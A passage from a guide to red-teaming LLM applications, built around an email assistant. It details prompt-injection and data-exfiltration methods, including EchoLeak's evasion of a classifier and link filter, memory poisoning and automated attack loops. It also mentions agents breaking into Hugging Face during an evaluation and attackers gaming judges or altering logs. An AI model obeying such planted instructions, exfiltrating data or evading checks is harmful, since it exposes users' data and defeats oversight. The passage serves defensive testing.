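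The team argues from cases like this that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal calculations to find changes to the input that make a forbidden answer more likely, and repeats this until the model produces one. This takes a lot of computing power and normally requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. It also targets only the model, while an attacker can combine weaknesses in several parts of an application. In one operation, the testers wrote all their prompt injections by hand. They used injections in a little-used language to discover the names of a product's internal functions, then used an indirect injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data.

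The team also cites an outside study of phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. The study examined 100 web pages that may have been designed to evade a phishing detector. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. This supports the claim that real attackers prefer easy methods, although the detector was not a language model.

Microsoft's evidence is much weaker on whether simple attacks work as well as computed ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a trial of both methods on the same targets, or say how often their simple attacks failed. They do not name the vision-language model or give a success rate for it. The operations they counted also date from October 2024 or earlier, and some defences have improved since.

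The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a better idea of how much the defences matter. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system they tested. Finding one for requests that could help someone misuse biology took 10 minutes in one test, using a publicly known method. It took more than seven hours and a new method in a test of another system released six months later. Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and requests outside biology were often easier to get through. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and found almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack.

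Microsoft's advice to try simple attacks first therefore holds up for most applications, but finding nothing in an afternoon does not show that a heavily defended system is safe. The email assistant would probably gain little from the strongest defences even if its model had them, because developers designed those defences to stop models from helping with weapons, and forwarding a price list is an ordinary office task.

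### What hand-testing misses

Testers can only recognise harm they understand. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still in English, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that most collections of attack prompts come from institutions in richer countries. Translating those prompts does not solve the problem, because an insult in one country may mean nothing in another. The testers in Kim and colleagues' study drew on their own lives instead. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built an attack around such a parent. Few outsiders would have known to try this attack, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't prove that outsiders would have missed the attacks its testers found.

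Testers' habits can also narrow a test. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers expect them. Another received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A manager told testers to skip attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed them. That assumption is risky, given how many systems the British institute broke with basic jailbreaks. A tester who has not seen the design and has time to try old attacks would correct some of these habits. At one company, though, the boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the red team should let the defenders win, and a new tester would not remove that kind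 of pressure.

The work is also tiring. Kim and colleagues' testers rated the effort 8.4 out of 10 on average after only 45 minutes, although 14 of the 20 would have liked more time. None of these studies measured how many flaws tired testers miss, but shorter sessions are a sensible precaution, especially when the tester also has to judge the answers.

Some testers also spend their days producing material that most people would avoid. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this work can be harder on people than content moderation, because red-teamers have to think and write like abusers, while moderators review what others have made. Much of their evidence comes from other settings. In one experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed signs of stress even though they knew it was not real. There is less direct evidence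 on red-teamers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content, but only nine did any red-teaming.

Kim and colleagues measured testers' distress and found that it rose during the session. The average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The testers also felt that others saw their group less favorably than they had thought before, though their own self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. Because the researchers took their measurements right after the session and had no control group, they could not tell how long the distress lasted or how much of it came from the attacks themselves. They had also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened team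 might fare worse.

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Kim and colleagues took precautions that would not cost a company much. They warned people about the material before they signed up, let them stop at any time on full pay, watched for signs of distress, and followed the session with a rest, a conversation about it and an offer of free counselling.

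## Testing retrieved documents, tools and agents

The stranger in the plan for the email assistant has no access to its chat window and can only send an email or supply a document, then wait for an employee to ask a question. Testers who imitate this attacker therefore start by planting material that the assistant will read later. They have to check the assistant's actions as well as its answers, because it can send a confidential file to an outsider and still give the employee an ordinary summary.

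### Private data, outside text and a way out

An attacker can steal private data through an application that has access to it, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily exploit any agent with all three abilities, because the model may follow instructions in anything it reads. This kind of theft fails if the application lacks any one of the three abilities. The email assistant has all three, and its mailbox tool alone gives it both private data and text written by strangers.

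Testers can easily overlook how data could leave an application, because it can leave without a tool for sending messages. If the interface displays images from the web, the model can write an image address that includes a confidential number. The employee's browser then requests the image, and the server at that address records the number. A link works the same way if the employee clicks it. A supposedly read-only assistant may therefore still leak data, so testers should list everything in the application that can contact an outside server.

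Willison lists 14 cases in which commercial products were vulnerable to this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This was reasonable because programmers can fix such routes in ordinary software, while nobody knows how to stop a model from ever following planted text. But the model still reads the attacker's instructions after such a fix, and the next feature that contacts the web may let data out again.

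Willison's three abilities explain data theft but not every serious harm. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer's email makes an assistant include a malicious link in its summary. The assistant can do this without private data and without sending anything out. An application that cannot send data out therefore still needs testing for false answers and for damaging actions such as deleting files.

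### Testing retrieval

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide from another OWASP project, treats retrieval as a separate way into the application, with access rights of its own. Its main test has a fixed order:

1. Testers put an instruction in a document and submit the document through the application's real intake process. They should include a unique phrase, so that they can find the text again.
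2. They ask ordinary questions and check whether the search tool returns the passage.
3. Once they know that it does, they check whether the model obeys the instruction.

Pasting the passage straight into the model's input is quicker, but it skips the software that extracts text from a file, divides it into chunks and stores them in a searchable index for the retrieval tool. This software can stop an attack by accident, for instance by splitting an instruction between two chunks. It can also help an attacker by turning white text on a white page into ordinary text.

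Checking separately whether the system retrieved the planted instruction prevents a false pass. If the assistant doesn't follow the instruction, the model may have resisted it or never received it, and the answer can look the same in both cases.

Testers should plant the document by a route the attacker could really use, such as editing a wiki, commenting on a support ticket or uploading a file to a shared drive. If they need an administrator's password to plant it, they learn little about what an outsider could do. The guide also recommends planting instructions in documents that match the question poorly, because some search tools combine several ranking methods and return unexpected passages. The chatbot that answered as a gerbil had retrieved a poorly matching document like this.

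Testers can also forge a document's author, date or source. They might submit the same payment instructions twice, once with no author and once under the finance director's name, and see whether the search tool ranks the second copy higher or the model relies on it more. If so, the company should take these details from its own records of who uploaded the file.

#### Access rights and deletion

Testers check access rights by querying the index directly, without going through the model, from accounts with different permissions. They compare the passages returned with what each account may open in the original document store. A common cause of failure is an index that copied the documents without their permissions. For the email assistant, the team can extend the plan's check on the salary file by searching for it as a payroll manager, then removing the manager from the payroll group and searching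 again. The second search shows whether the index still holds the old permissions.

The OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure if retrieval returns a forbidden passage, even when the model does not use it. An instruction planted in a later email could still cause the model to use the passage.

To check that deletion works, testers delete one document, correct a second and restrict access to a third, then search for the old text in the index and in any cache (a temporary store of recent results). They should record how long the old text remains, because an index that updates overnight could keep serving a poisoned document for hours after someone removes the original. The company's plan for responding to an attack has to allow for that delay.

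The index itself may also be worth stealing. Many search tools store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct text from these numbers. The guide advises testers to attempt this with the access that a stolen database password or backup would give. For most teams this test is a lower priority than checking permissions, but it matters if the company protects the index less carefully than the documents.

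The guide gives no figures for how often each test finds a problem. It states that many retrieval failures come from how the software is configured rather than how the model behaves, and that teams that test only with prompts will miss them. A team therefore needs both someone who understands the search system and people who are good at writing attacks.

### Testing tools and what the agent may do

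The guide advises testers to confirm that an agent's controls work in normal use before attacking them. If the email assistant never asks for approval, even for an innocent message, the control was already missing, so an attack that sends mail without approval has not defeated it.

Testers then plant an instruction at each of the plan's entry points and in the text that each tool returns, one place at a time. Text from each place may pass through different filters, so a good result for email is weak evidence that the agent will handle attachments safely. Long conversations need separate runs, because an agent that resists an instruction in the first message may follow it after ten messages. The guide also suggests testing when the model's input is near its length limit, when a tool has returned an error or when a task is half finished.

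#### Calling the gateway directly

An agent's tool requests pass through a gateway, the software that decides whether to carry out each one. Testers can submit requests to the gateway themselves, as in an assumed-breach test. This shows whether the gateway enforces a limit or the limit exists only in the system prompt, where a successful injection can override it.

Suppose the email assistant's system prompt forbids it from sending attachments outside the company without approval. A tester asks the gateway to send a harmless file to an outside test address. If the gateway sends it, the company's files are protected from an attacker only as long as the model follows its prompt. The tester should also alter the details of permitted requests, for example by taking a request to read the employee's own mailbox and replacing the mailbox identifier with a colleague's. A gateway that checks only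 the name of the tool would allow both requests.

Tests of the gateway don't measure how often an attacker could get the model to issue such a request, but a company that finds a missing limit can add it without knowing this. Testers should also check whether the agent can alter or suppress its own logs, since investigators would rely on them after a real attack.

#### Detecting success

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each planted instruction with a check on what the application does. In its example, a support ticket contains a hidden instruction to fetch a database password and put it in the reply. The check looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside. Scanning the reply for a password would be less reliable, because the model could disguise it or send it another way.

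Testers also need their own server to receive leaked data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes *ShadowLeak*, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A crafted email made the agent search a Gmail inbox and visit an attacker's web address that contained the results. The request came from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the employee's computer could have missed it, but a test server would have recorded it. The researchers reported success in every repeated test, though under controlled conditions.

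The same set of tests should include harmless documents and ordinary requests, to check that the assistant still handles them. A company could stop every planted instruction by blocking all outside email, but the assistant would no longer be useful to its employees.

### Memory, other agents and human approval

Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and a planted instruction that reaches those notes can outlast the document it came from. Businesses already try to exploit this. Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, including a request to remember the company as a trusted source. It identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but didn't measure how many assistants changed their advice as a result. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot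 by continually asking it questions* reported that the security company Varonis had used lasting changes to memory in an attack that leaked data from Copilot. Microsoft has patched that flaw.

If the email assistant had a memory, a tester could give it a document asking it to remember that an invented supplier is the company's preferred one. The tester would then:

- inspect the stored notes, if the application allows it;
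- start a new conversation, without the document, and ask which supplier to use;
- delete the document and ask again in another new conversation;
- clear the memory and ask once more;
- put the same question from a second account that never received the document.

If the false preference disappears only when the tester clears the memory, deleting the document was not enough. If the preference appears in the second account, one employee's conversation can affect another's, which is much more serious.

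#### Messages between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One version of the email assistant might use one agent to read messages, another to send them, and a third, the orchestrator, to assign tasks. This can be a good defence if the reading agent can't act on what it reads. But an instruction from a stranger's email may reach the sending agent as a request from another agent, and the sending agent may be set up to follow such requests.

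Testers can plant an instruction in an email and read the messages between the agents to see how far it travels. They can also write to the sending agent under the reading agent's name to find out whether anything checks who sent the message. They can then have the reading agent ask for something it could not do itself, such as opening the salary file. If the sending agent complies, dividing the work between agents has given the attacker more access, and the company should tie each request to the permissions of the employee who started the task. Testers also need to check the software that carries the messages, which may have ordinary security flaws.

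#### Human approval

An approval step protects the company only if the person approving can recognise a bad request. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusing requests or repetition can weaken this protection. The team could split consenting employees into two groups, giving the first a single harmful request to judge and the second the same request after 40 routine ones. If the second group approves it more often, the assistant is probably asking for approval too often. Requiring approval only for, say, messages to new outside addresses would give people fewer requests and a better reason to read each one.

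Testers should also find out where the text on the approval screen comes from. If the model writes that text, a planted instruction can make it describe a leaked price list as a meeting reminder. The software should instead show the recipient, message and attachments from the request it is about to carry out.

### One indirect-injection test of the email assistant

For a complete test, the team could use the copy of the assistant described in the plan, with an invented price list that the employee may read but a supplier may not. The team would write two versions of a delivery schedule, one harmless and one with a hidden instruction to send the price list to an outside test address. Both would contain unique phrases. The assistant's settings would let it send mail without approval, as in the earlier example.

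The testers first submit the harmless schedule and ask about the supplier's deliveries, to confirm that retrieval works and the assistant sends nothing. They then remove that schedule, send the altered version from an outside account and wait for the company's software to file the attachment. Once they find the altered version's unique phrase in the index, they ask 20 ordinary questions about the supplier, each in a new conversation. For every run, they record the passages retrieved, the tools requested and any message that arrives at the test address.

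| Where the failure lies | What the testers find | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The index contains text that a human reader could not see, or holds an outsider's document with no record of its origin | Remove hidden text; record where each document came from; keep outsiders' documents in a separate index |
| Retrieval | The search tool returns the schedule for unrelated questions, or returns documents that the employee may not open | Reject poor matches; apply each document's permissions at the time of the search |
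| Model | The model asks to send the price list because the schedule told it to | Mark outside text more clearly; add a detector; use a more resistant model |
| Permission | The software sends the price list without the employee's approval | Enforce approval in the gateway; restrict recipients; block sending once the model has read outside text |

The table separates faults that produce the same visible result. If an employee asks about a supplier's deliveries and the search tool returns that supplier's schedule, retrieval has worked correctly even though the schedule contains the attack, so changing the search tool would be the wrong fix.

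Suppose that the search tool returns the schedule in 12 of the 20 runs, and that the model asks to send the price list in three of those 12. The software sends it all three times. The attack has succeeded in 15% of runs, but in 25% of the runs in which the model read the instruction. An attacker who wrote a document that matched more questions could raise the overall rate without making the instruction any more persuasive. (These numbers are invented, and a real test would need more runs for a reliable rate.)

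The company should fix the permission failure first. Once the gateway requires approval, the model may still try to send the price list, but the gateway will hold the message until the employee has seen it. A better detector might reduce the three requests to one, but the company would still be exposed to anyone willing to send several emails. Microsoft similarly advises developers to assume that indirect injection will happen and to design systems that contain it.

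If an early defence stops the test, the team should record this and then insert the passage by hand past that defence. For example, if the software removes the hidden text, testers can add the instruction to the search results and see what the model and gateway do. They should report these runs separately, because the runs show what would happen if someone got past the first defence but don't show that anyone can get past it.

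### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak this material. They called the attack EchoLeak. It is zero-click, meaning that it works without the victim opening the email or clicking anything, as long as they use Copilot normally.

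*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account of how they got past each defence. Microsoft used a classifier to detect planted instructions. The researchers worded the instructions in their email as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let the email through.

The email also had to come up in Copilot's searches. The researchers did not know how the search tool worked, so they wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office subjects and repeated the instructions in each. Questions on any of these subjects could then bring the email into the model's input.

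The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information available to it and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company directed the model to use the company's internal data without the user's consent.

The researchers still had to get the data out. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. An employee would have had to click such a link, so the researchers used an image instead, which the browser loads automatically. The browser would not contact the researchers' server because it was not on a list of permitted sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other web addresses, and the data reached the researchers through that service. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so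 the employee would have had little reason to suspect the email.

The attack worked only because the model followed the attacker's instructions and the software around it had ordinary flaws. Testing the model alone would have missed the flaws in the link filter and the Teams service, while a conventional web test might have found the Teams flaw without showing why it mattered. The case therefore supports Sinha and colleagues' argument for testing the parts together.

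#### The fix and what it left open

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't need to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June, rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, nevertheless call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That is too strong, given the cases on Willison's list. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that earlier attacks on major products either needed the user to direct the chatbot to malicious material or could extract only limited data. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks, though, so it has an interest in presenting this one as new.

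Reddy and Gujral propose several fixes, including tighter limits on the sites that the browser may contact and tags that tell the model to ignore commands in outside text. The limits are safer because the browser enforces them whatever the model writes. Tags may be much less effective, given what Ye and colleagues found about role tags. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the model's input. This would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also prevent the email assistant from checking a supplier's emailed request against company policy.

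Later attacks on Copilot suggest that blocking one route for stolen data at a time is not enough. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a one-click attack that combined prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw. On 3 December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks, found by the laboratory that had discovered EchoLeak and is now part of Cato Networks. Each began with an email, as EchoLeak had. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft patched the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks. They concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365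 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026).

The route through code is particularly useful to testers because they can check it without writing a prompt injection. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox, the closed environment in which Copilot runs code, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. A tester can check a claim like this by running a few lines of harmless code in the sandbox that try to contact a test server.

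## Automating the attacks

The plan for the email assistant includes at least 600 runs. Doing them by hand would take days, and testers who find an idea that works tend to reuse it. A program can run them overnight, and a second model can write new attacks based on the assistant's answers. A person still has to decide what counts as harm and check the program's reports.

### The attack loop

An automated test has a target, an attacker that writes inputs and a judge that scores the results. In NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from a security company, the attacker and the judge are both language models, though either can be a simple program. The basic loop looks like this:

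```
history = empty
repeat up to the attempt limit:
    input  = attacker(goal, description of application, history)
    result = application(input)      # its answer and its actions
    score  = judge(goal, result)
    log(input, result, score)
    if score = success:
        stop and pass the log to a person
    add input, result and score to history
report that this search found nothing
```

The goal might be to make the email assistant send the price list to an outside test address. A yes-or-no score gives the attacker little guidance while every attempt is failing, so testers can give partial credit, for instance when the assistant opens the price list but doesn't send it.

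Testers also choose how much the attacker sees. The stranger in the plan cannot read the assistant's answers to an employee and learns only whether anything arrives. An attacker program that sees every answer and tool request will probably find weaknesses faster, but testers should report that it had this advantage. The advantage is realistic if criminals can buy the same product and practise on their own copy.

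Promptfoo's *Architecture*, part of the documentation for a popular testing tool, describes a loop that rewords an attack until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of attempts. Stopping at the first success saves money but produces only one example for each goal and no reliable success rate. If the 80th wording works, testers have to run it again in new conversations to learn whether it works often or succeeded by chance.

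### Fixed lists, mutations and attacker models

The cheapest automated test replays a fixed list of known attacks, so it needs no attacker model. Because the list stays the same, a team can compare one version of the application with the next. The test will find old flaws that nobody fixed or that a software change brought back. However, model makers can train against any public list.

Mutation uses rules to change known attacks, for example by swapping in synonyms, encoding the text or altering its layout. It takes little more effort than replaying the attacks unchanged, and it mainly shows whether a filter recognises an attack only in its original wording.

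An attacker model can read each refusal and write a new prompt in response. In a multi-turn attack, it carries on a whole conversation with the target. The Crescendo method, for example, automates gradual escalation and returns to an earlier point in the conversation when the target refuses.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* estimates the cost of each method and how much it raises the attack success rate:

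| Method | Cost | Estimated increase in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying known jailbreaks | Low | 20–30% |
| Encoding or respelling the request | Low | 0–30% |
| Attacker model refining a single message | High | 60–80% |
| Attacker model escalating over a conversation | High | 70–90% |

These are a vendor's estimates, so they are more useful as a rough ranking than as a forecast for any particular application. Expensive methods are not always better. Promptfoo also rates gradient-based search as high in cost but expects it to add no more than 10%. That estimate fits Microsoft's advice to try simple attacks first.

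If the attacker sends ten messages and a model judges every answer, one conversation takes at least 30 model calls. At that rate, the plan's 600 runs would take 18,000 calls, compared with 1,800 for 600 single messages. A sensible team would replay and mutate known attacks on every route, and use conversations only on routes where a successful attack would do serious harm. It should also vary its methods. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, recommends running a mix of strategies because its attacker models do not adapt their approach to the type of harm.

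### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An ordinary attacker model does not learn from one search to the next. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by rewarding successful attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for a response with no usable attack. The training usually raised the model's success rate.

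Training an attacker model works badly against a target that almost never fails. A common method has the attacker write a group of attacks on the same task and learn from the differences in their scores. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that the attacker learns nothing from a group unless it contains both a success and a failure. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds and each group contains ten, about 99% of the groups contain no successes (0.999^10) and are useless for training. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, which means starting with easier problems.

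OpenAI has used far more computing power. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on OpenAI's browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, July 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defending agents, which were learning at the same time. The attacker found more successful prompt injections than human red-teamers did, and it worked on models and environments it had not trained on. Its training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

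Few companies that build applications could afford this. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) notes that attacker models trained at lower cost transfer poorly to new target models, so a company might have to train again whenever it changed its supplier. An attacker model that refines each attempt without special training is usually the better choice for an application team. Training makes more sense for a model's maker, which can spread the cost over every product that uses the model.

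### OWASP's nine-step test for prompt injection

The OWASP AI Exchange sets out an automated test for prompt injection in nine steps:

1. Collect known attacks from a public repository or a tool, and check that they cover the main strategies. Set aside any whose success the company would accept.
2. Tailor them to the application. A car dealer's chatbot might do harm by quoting a price, which would be harmless in most other products.
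3. Pair each attack with a detector, and automate both.
4. Include indirect injections, and send them in by the route that untrusted content really takes.
5. Add variations, such as synonyms and encodings.
6. Run everything several times, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live product.
7. Examine the successes to see how much harm each could do. If the application gave dangerous information, for example, consider how easily the user could have found it elsewhere.
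8. Decide whether the application passes, given the severity and likelihood of the harm. An attack that sets off an alert may be acceptable if the company can respond in time.
9. Repeat the test regularly, at least before each deployment, and update the attacks and detectors.

The guide warns against taking much comfort from the fifth step. If an attack works but small changes to it fail, that mainly stops casual users, because anyone more determined can get a tool that generates variations. The guide also advises against dismissing a rare result when the harm would be severe.

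#### Choosing a detector

The detector needs as much thought as the attack. In one of the guide's examples, the tester asks for John's phone number and the detector looks for any series of digits. That detector would flag an order number or a date, and miss a phone number written out in words. A team using invented data can do better by giving John a unique number and searching for it in several forms. The test server described earlier can act as the detector for an agent's actions. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, have no pattern to search for, so a model or a person has to judge them.

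#### Using production settings

Many tools can connect directly to a model, which is easier than connecting to the application around it. For the email assistant, testing the model alone would give misleading results. Some attacks would succeed that the live product's filters would have stopped, and others would seem harmless because the model had no mailbox to search and no way to send anything. The guide therefore tells testers to send attacks to the application's interface.

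Rate limits are easy to forget because they interrupt testing. If the live assistant locks an account after 20 suspicious requests, a test with the lock switched off shows only what an attacker with many accounts could do. The team can run the test both ways if it reports the results separately.

### PyRIT, garak and promptfoo

PyRIT, garak and promptfoo are free, open-source tools that can test whole applications as well as bare models. They overlap a good deal but suit different jobs.

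| Tool | Who maintains it now | Design | Use for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft's AI red team and outside contributors | Parts that testers combine into their own attacks | Attacks that cross several parts of the application |
| garak | NVIDIA and outside contributors | A scanner with a large library of ready-made tests | A first scan for known weaknesses |
| promptfoo | OpenAI, with outside contributors | Tests generated from a description of the application | Checking company rules after every software change |

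Microsoft's *PyRIT* can run from a command line or a graphical interface, but its main attraction is that testers can recombine its parts. A dataset supplies a prompt, converters change it, a target receives it and a scorer assesses the result. Converters can be stacked, for example to translate a prompt and then put it in a Word document. Microsoft explains that the target can be a storage account instead of a model. PyRIT could therefore plant a poisoned delivery schedule there before asking an AI assistant about deliveries, but a tester would have to write the code for this.

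Testers can start a scan with one command in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. It has more than 190 probes, each with prompts designed to expose a particular weakness and a set of recommended detectors. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt and reports the failure rate. In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT was vulnerable to more encoded attacks than an older GPT-3 model, so a product can become easier to attack when its developers upgrade the model. NVIDIA also labels the probes with techniques from Inie and colleagues' interviews, which helps a team see which techniques it has tried.

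Promptfoo's users describe the application and its rules in a configuration file. Plugins then generate attacks for each type of harm, five per plugin by default, and strategies determine how to deliver them. The company could add its own rule that the assistant must not send confidential documents outside the company without approval, and test that rule separately for a junior employee and a payroll manager.

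OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of promptfoo on 9 March and promised to continue the open-source project. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to the free tool and offers large companies a managed service. The tool's default attacker is an OpenAI model, and the same setting controls the judge. If the application also uses an OpenAI model, the attacker, the judge and the target all come from one company. That doesn't prove the scores are biased, but a team can easily check by having another company's model judge a sample of the results.

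Testers should also check where their data goes. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the tool uses a remote service to generate attacks by default, so a detailed description of the assistant's tools and defences could leave the company. Users can turn this off, but the attacks may then be lower in quality. Promptfoo also warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases. The consent in the plan came from the maker of the assistant's model, so the team may also need permission from the attacker model's provider.

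### Automated and manual attempts on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems, usually by extracting a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the site.

One study found that people who used automation at some point on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Only 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved any automation, and in 187 of those the user also worked manually. The success rate was 76.9% with automation alone and 63.1% when users combined it with manual work.

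The site did not record who used a script, so the researchers had to infer it. They grouped each user's attempts into sessions and labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and manual if it had ten requests or fewer. They used a classifier and two language models to help label the rest, and say they probably counted some manual sessions as automated.

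These rules partly measure persistence, because someone who typed three prompts and lost interest counts as a manual failure, while anyone who sent thousands of requests counts as automated. People who can write a script may also be more skilled. Other selection effects make automation look less effective. Users had no reason to automate a challenge they could solve in minutes, and some probably turned to scripts only after failing by hand. This could explain why mixing the two methods did worse than automation alone, although Mulla and colleagues recommend combining them. Because the study did not assign people to methods at random, it cannot show how much of the gap automation caused.

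The study's success rates are more reliable than some of its other figures, which conflict. An average of 472.5 attempts in each of 868 automated sessions would total about 410,000, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. The paper also describes successful manual attempts as 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but its median times, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ almost eightfold.

The study's examples show what each method is good at. On a challenge with a hidden database table, one script failed 613 times before a slightly altered request worked. Few people would have persisted that long. The successful answer began with a refusal before listing the table's contents, so a detector that looked for refusals would have recorded another failure. On another challenge, someone working by hand got the secret on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a game.

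#### What still needs a person

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that automation should not replace human judgement. Their team used to test entirely by hand but now uses PyRIT to support its testing, which lets it cover more risks and estimate how often failures occur. People still decide which risks matter, design attacks that combine several weaknesses and recognise new kinds of harm. The team has found model judges reliable for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where it has relied on experts.

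In one operation, the team held long conversations with chatbots, posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for distinguishing acceptable answers from risky ones. A program could generate thousands of these conversations, but they would be of little use until someone works out how to judge them.

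This is compatible with the Crucible results, because a Crucible challenge has one goal and a definite way to check success, so attacks on it can be scripted without judging harm. Automation also suits attempts to extract the email assistant's price list, which resembles a Crucible secret. Judging whether a summary of a supplier's contract would mislead a manager is much more like the cases that Microsoft leaves to people.

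### Misleading successes

An automated attacker can succeed hundreds of times using one trick. *AutoPI* (2026) separates the success rate from coverage, the number of distinct ways of building an injection that the attacker can make work. Most automated attackers optimise for success, which does little to encourage a search for other methods once one works. Some trained attackers are rewarded for varying their wording, as *PIPETTE* (2026) notes, but two attacks with no phrases in common can still rely on the same false claim of urgency.

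Testers should group successful attacks by technique and weakness before counting them. If 290 of 300 successful attacks on an email assistant claim that a payment is urgent and the other ten imitate the model's reasoning, the team has two techniques to report, and perhaps one weakness if both exploit a missing approval step. The team can then ban the urgency trick and run the automated attacker again to look for other techniques.

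An attacker can also learn to earn rewards without causing any harm. The researchers who trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker took its rewards from garak's detectors, and any attacker trained this way could learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. If the detector for John's phone number accepts any digits, the attacker may learn to ask for today's date. It could also put a forbidden phrase in its own message and get the assistant to quote it.

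Attackers guided by a judge can find such loopholes without any training, by repeating whatever scored well. Testers can reduce the risk by withholding the judge's instructions from the attacker and ignoring text that the answer repeats from the attack. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a file on the test server, is harder to fake. Testers should also rescore the successes with a second judge that did not guide the search, and have a person read a sample of them. The person should read some failures too, because a judge that misses real harm makes an application look safe. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* similarly warns against treating a clean run as proof of safety.

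### Containing the attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A red team that gives tools to its automated attacker takes a similar risk, because a program rewarded for finding a way into one system may try to get into others.

Most tests of an application don't need an attacker model with tools. The model can return text, and ordinary code can send that text to a single fixed address, so the model can't contact anything else, whatever it writes. Testers should start with this arrangement and add tools only for attacks that require them, such as those that adapt a script after each failure.

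An attacker that can run code needs stronger limits:

- It should run on a temporary machine with no real passwords, and with network access only to the test copy and any model service it needs. The team should check every permitted address, since one of them might relay traffic elsewhere, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.
- The judge, the logs and the attempt counter belong on another machine that the attacker cannot change. Otherwise it could raise its own score or remove the evidence.
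- Attackers running in parallel should not share files or messages unless the test is about cooperation.
- Software outside the attacker's control should end the run when it reaches a limit on time, requests or spending.

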